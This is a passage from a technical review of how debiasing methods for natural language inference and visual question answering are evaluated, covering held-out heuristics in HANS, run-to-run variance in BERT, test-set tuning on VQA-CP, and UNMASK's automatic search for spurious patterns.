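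If researchers withhold only a template, its counterpart with the opposite label may stay in training, and the model may learn a new wrong rule from it. This apparently happened when BERT scored 0% on withheld passives. Withholding the whole construction avoids this problem, but other constructions in the training data still provide counterexamples to the same heuristic. Only withholding the whole heuristic, with all its constructions, tests whether a model avoids a heuristic that its training did not target.

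The three HANS heuristics are poor candidates for a held-out test because they are nested. McCoy and colleagues chose pairs for the broader heuristics that don't fit the narrower ones, but any pair that fits a narrower heuristic also fits the broader ones. The table counts the non-entailed subcases in each group that contradict each heuristic.

| HANS group | Contradict lexical overlap | Contradict subsequence | Contradict constituent |
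|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Subsequence | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Constituent | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Leaving the lexical overlap group out of training removes only five of the fifteen subcases that contradict that heuristic. Leaving out the constituent group removes every subcase that contradicts the constituent heuristic, but the other ten subcases can still train the model not to predict entailment from shared words, so passing the test would be weak evidence that the model avoids held-out heuristics.

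A failure would also be ambiguous, because a model can adopt a broad heuristic and still make exceptions for special cases, as McCoy and colleagues point out. This might explain why BERT did better on the constituent pairs than on the subsequence pairs, although the constituent constructions may also be easier. A safer test treats the three heuristics as one family, holds out all of HANS, and counters an unrelated heuristic in training, such as one based on negation or sentence length.

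Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) held out whole cues in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, which tests models that answer questions about images. They collected 124 cues, such as ski poles that lead a model to say a walking person is skiing. They used 70% of the cues for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on one real image per training cue raised its accuracy on unseen cues from 35.2% to 45.6%. Fine-tuning on ten synthetic images per cue instead raised it to 78.4%.

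This is a much larger gain on unseen cues than in the NLI experiments, but it came with a 14% loss in overall performance. The cue points to a wrong answer in every test image, so a model could also improve by learning to avoid the most obvious answer. The loss on ordinary questions would fit that explanation, though Yang and colleagues instead suggest that models depend on shortcuts for some of their normal performance. The held-out cues may also resemble the training cues, since 70% of cues belong to two of the six categories, visually dominant objects and objects that often appear together. Holding out a whole category would be a harder test.

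### Differences between training runs

A gain on a held-out heuristic may be due to chance. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. The table shows the range of scores, with standard deviations in percentage points. All HANS rows are for non-entailed pairs.

| Test | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
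|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | below 0.5 |
| Lexical overlap, all five subcases | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| – Subject-object swap | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| – Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| – Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| – Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| – Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |
| Subsequence, all five subcases | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| Constituent, all five subcases | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

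On MNLI, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average, so the ordinary scores would not show these differences. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights, and McCoy and colleagues suspect the scores would vary even more if the pretraining were repeated for each run.

If scores have a standard deviation of 12 points across runs, the difference between two runs of the same training method has a standard deviation of about 17 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 10 points at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 23 runs of each method, but many debiasing studies use three to five.

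Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, found similar instability in several other models, including RoBERTa and XLNet. They traced it to the similarity of the test examples. Let *c*ᵢ be 1 if the model labels pair *i* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Over *N* pairs, the variance of the accuracy is

(1/*N*²) × [Σᵢ Var(*c*ᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(*c*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ)]

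The first sum comes from uncertainty about individual pairs, and the second from pairs that models tend to get right or wrong together. On the unstable test sets, the second sum was much larger.

The subject-object swaps show the size of this effect. If BERT's errors on the 1,000 swapped pairs were independent, a mean accuracy of 19% would give a standard deviation of about 1.2 points between runs. The actual standard deviation was 17 points, about what five independent pairs would give. Generating more sentences from the same template therefore barely makes the result more reliable. More training runs and more varied test sentences would help more. Zhou and colleagues recommend using varied test sets and reporting the two parts of the variance separately.

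### Choosing settings without the held-out test

Debiasing methods have settings, such as the strength of the correction, and ordinary validation data is a poor basis for choosing them. Zhou and colleagues saved each model repeatedly during training and compared its scores on different datasets. Scores on MNLI and SNLI had correlations above 0.95 with each other but low correlations with scores on many of the challenge sets. On a test of numerical reasoning, accuracy could change dramatically from one saved version to the next.

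This can tempt researchers to choose settings on the challenge set itself, especially because HANS has no development set. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues note that Clark and colleagues had selected models this way. For a fair comparison, they tried five values of the focal loss's γ on HANS. The best one raised HANS accuracy from 69.3% to 72.0%, while MNLI accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.8%. More than a quarter of the total HANS gain over ordinary BERT therefore came from tuning on HANS. Even if no HANS pair enters the training data, such tuning uses information about the heuristic that is supposed to be held out.

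Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed how misleading this can become. They studied VQA-CP, a dataset of questions about images in which the common answers to each question type differ between training and test. If the answer to most questions starting with "Is there a" is "yes" in training, the answer to most of them is "no" in the test. VQA-CP has no official validation set either, and most of the methods they reviewed were tuned on the test set.

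They wrote a program that ignores the image and picks a random answer, favouring answers that were rare in training for that type of question. It scored 83% on yes/no questions and 49% on questions about numbers, higher than any published method they compared. They also took an ordinary trained model and ruled out its first choice on every question. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 43% to 82% on the test, but fell from 79% to 44% on questions distributed like the training data.

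Researchers often missed losses in ordinary performance because they measured it only after retraining the model on a more balanced dataset. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both ordinary and out-of-distribution data. For NLI, this means reporting MNLI accuracy for the same model that was tested on the held-out heuristics, without retraining it or changing its settings.

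One solution is to choose settings on a second held-out heuristic. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* sets aside 10% of its cues for this purpose. With word overlap, negation and sentence length, researchers could counter negation, choose settings on length and test on overlap. Assigning these roles in every possible way gives six experiments. Each would counter only one heuristic, so a longer list of heuristics would be better.

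### Gains from avoiding one label

Bhargava and colleagues point out that a model guessing at random among its three labels will answer "not entailed" more often than "entailed" on HANS, because neutral and contradiction both count as "not entailed". The table shows this and an invented example of a model that improves on non-entailed pairs without learning anything.

| Model | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs | Average |
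|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among three labels | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Ordinary model | 98% | 20% | 59% |
| Same model, with 40% of its "entailment" answers changed to "neutral" at random | 59% | 52% | 55% |

A study that reported only the non-entailed pairs would record a gain of 32 points for the last model, even though the model has become worse at telling entailed pairs from non-entailed ones. This can happen with real methods. *UNMASK* (2026) tested LEACE, which erases chosen features from a model's internal representation. On RoBERTa, LEACE raised accuracy on the non-entailed pairs from 81% to 95% for lexical overlap, from 30% to 59% for subsequence and from 41% to 63% for constituent. But accuracy on the entailed pairs fell to 59%, and overall HANS accuracy fell from 74.5% to 71.6%.

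The average of the two halves exposes random refusals, but it can still rise when a model only lowers its probability of entailment on every pair. Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 0.95 and 0.85 on two entailed pairs, and 0.75 and 0.60 on two non-entailed ones, with the rest going to neutral. It labels all four as entailment, so its average accuracy is 50%. If debiasing divides the odds of entailment by 4 on every pair, the probabilities become 0.83, 0.59, 0.43 and 0.27, and all four answers are correct. To detect such a shift, researchers can also report how often a model gives a random entailed pair a higher probability of entailment than a random non-entailed one. Here, that figure is 100% both before and after debiasing.

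How the labels are merged can also matter. If a model gives entailment 0.40, neutral 0.35 and contradiction 0.25, its top label is entailment, but the other two add up to 0.60. McCoy and colleagues used the top label for HANS and found that adding the probabilities made little difference, because their models nearly always gave one label more than 0.50. The choice could matter more with a debiasing method that makes models less confident.

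Other held-out heuristics have the same problem with different labels. If negation is the held-out cue, a model can improve its score by predicting contradiction less often overall. Testing the model on pairs without negation as well would reveal this, because it would wrongly predict contradiction less often on those pairs too.

### Finding heuristics to hold out

Researchers have known about the word-overlap and negation heuristics for years, so a large language model's pretraining data may include both the heuristics and the tests for them. A newly discovered heuristic would make a better held-out test. *UNMASK* searches automatically for candidate heuristics and checks whether a trained model uses them.

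The search starts with 5,000 MNLI pairs without their labels. GPT-4o reads them in batches of 40 and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch, each with a line of code that tests whether a pair contains the pattern. For example, one line checks whether the hypothesis contains a word such as "never", "no" or "didn't". Because the code can compare the two sentences, it can also detect word overlap, which Alavi's automatic search missed. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and GPT-4o corrects it where necessary.

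*UNMASK* started with 625 patterns and removed the faulty and duplicate ones, which left 172. It then kept only those that were significantly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part. From these, it selected the ten with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision.

An association in the data doesn't show that a model uses the pattern, so there are two further checks. The first uses pairs that contain the pattern but don't have the label associated with it. A pattern passes if the model predicts that label more often on these pairs than on similar pairs without the pattern. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.

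For the second check, GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. In one MNLI contradiction, the premise is that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal can take the pagoda form. The hypothesis uses "neither" and "nor" to deny this, giving the reason that "no one knows this construction style". In the rewritten version, the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the original label. *UNMASK* counts the pattern as used if the model's probability for the label the pattern suggests falls significantly after the rewrite, by more than 3 percentage points on average.

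By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Removing the overlap patterns lowered BERT's probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points, and removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered its probability of contradiction by 8 points. The pattern with the strongest association in the data did not meet the standard for either model. It pairs "always" or a similar word in the premise with "never" or a similar word in the hypothesis. But the average drop was 7 points and only 27 pairs were available for the test, so the models may rely on this pattern without the test having enough data to show it.

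A drop in probability isn't conclusive either. The edit to the temple example removed four of the ten patterns at once, so we can't tell which one mattered. Rewriting an entailed pair to reduce word overlap may also make the inference harder, which would lower the probability of entailment even for a model that ignored overlap. Control edits of a similar size that leave the pattern in place would help separate these effects. A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 edited NLI pairs clearly kept their original label.

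The ten patterns also cover only three kinds of heuristic, since three measure word overlap, six involve negation or absolute words such as "always", and one compares sentence lengths. Holding out one overlap pattern while countering the other two would repeat the problem with HANS, so the list supports only three separate rounds of testing. The search also can't find heuristics that are hard to express in code, such as those based on topic or style. GPT-4o may have read about the best-known heuristics, so its finding them is weak evidence that it could find unknown ones.

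*UNMASK* did not systematically hold out any of its patterns, but one of its comparisons comes close to doing so. For NLI, a method called SCER targeted only negation, whereas HANS tests overlap. The table gives average accuracy on non-entailed pairs over three runs.

| Model | Training | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% | 52.4% |
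| BERT | SCER against negation | 36.0% | 6.7% | 21.2% | 59.6% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 80.5% | 30.2% | 40.7% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa | SCER against negation | 81.8% | 27.8% | 46.0% | 75.3% |

For BERT, this looks like substantial transfer to a held-out heuristic. A general bias against predicting entailment doesn't explain it, because accuracy on the entailed pairs stayed above 97%. But the ordinary BERT models were unusually weak. They scored 9.5% on lexical overlap, compared with an average of 28% in the 100 runs of McCoy and colleagues, so much of the gain to 36.0% could come from the weak baseline. The constituent score of 21.2% is harder to attribute to the baseline, since it is about two standard deviations above the average of those runs. Negation and overlap also aren't fully separate in MNLI, because about half of the counterexamples to lexical overlap have a negation only in the premise.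 For RoBERTa, the changes are small and go in both directions.
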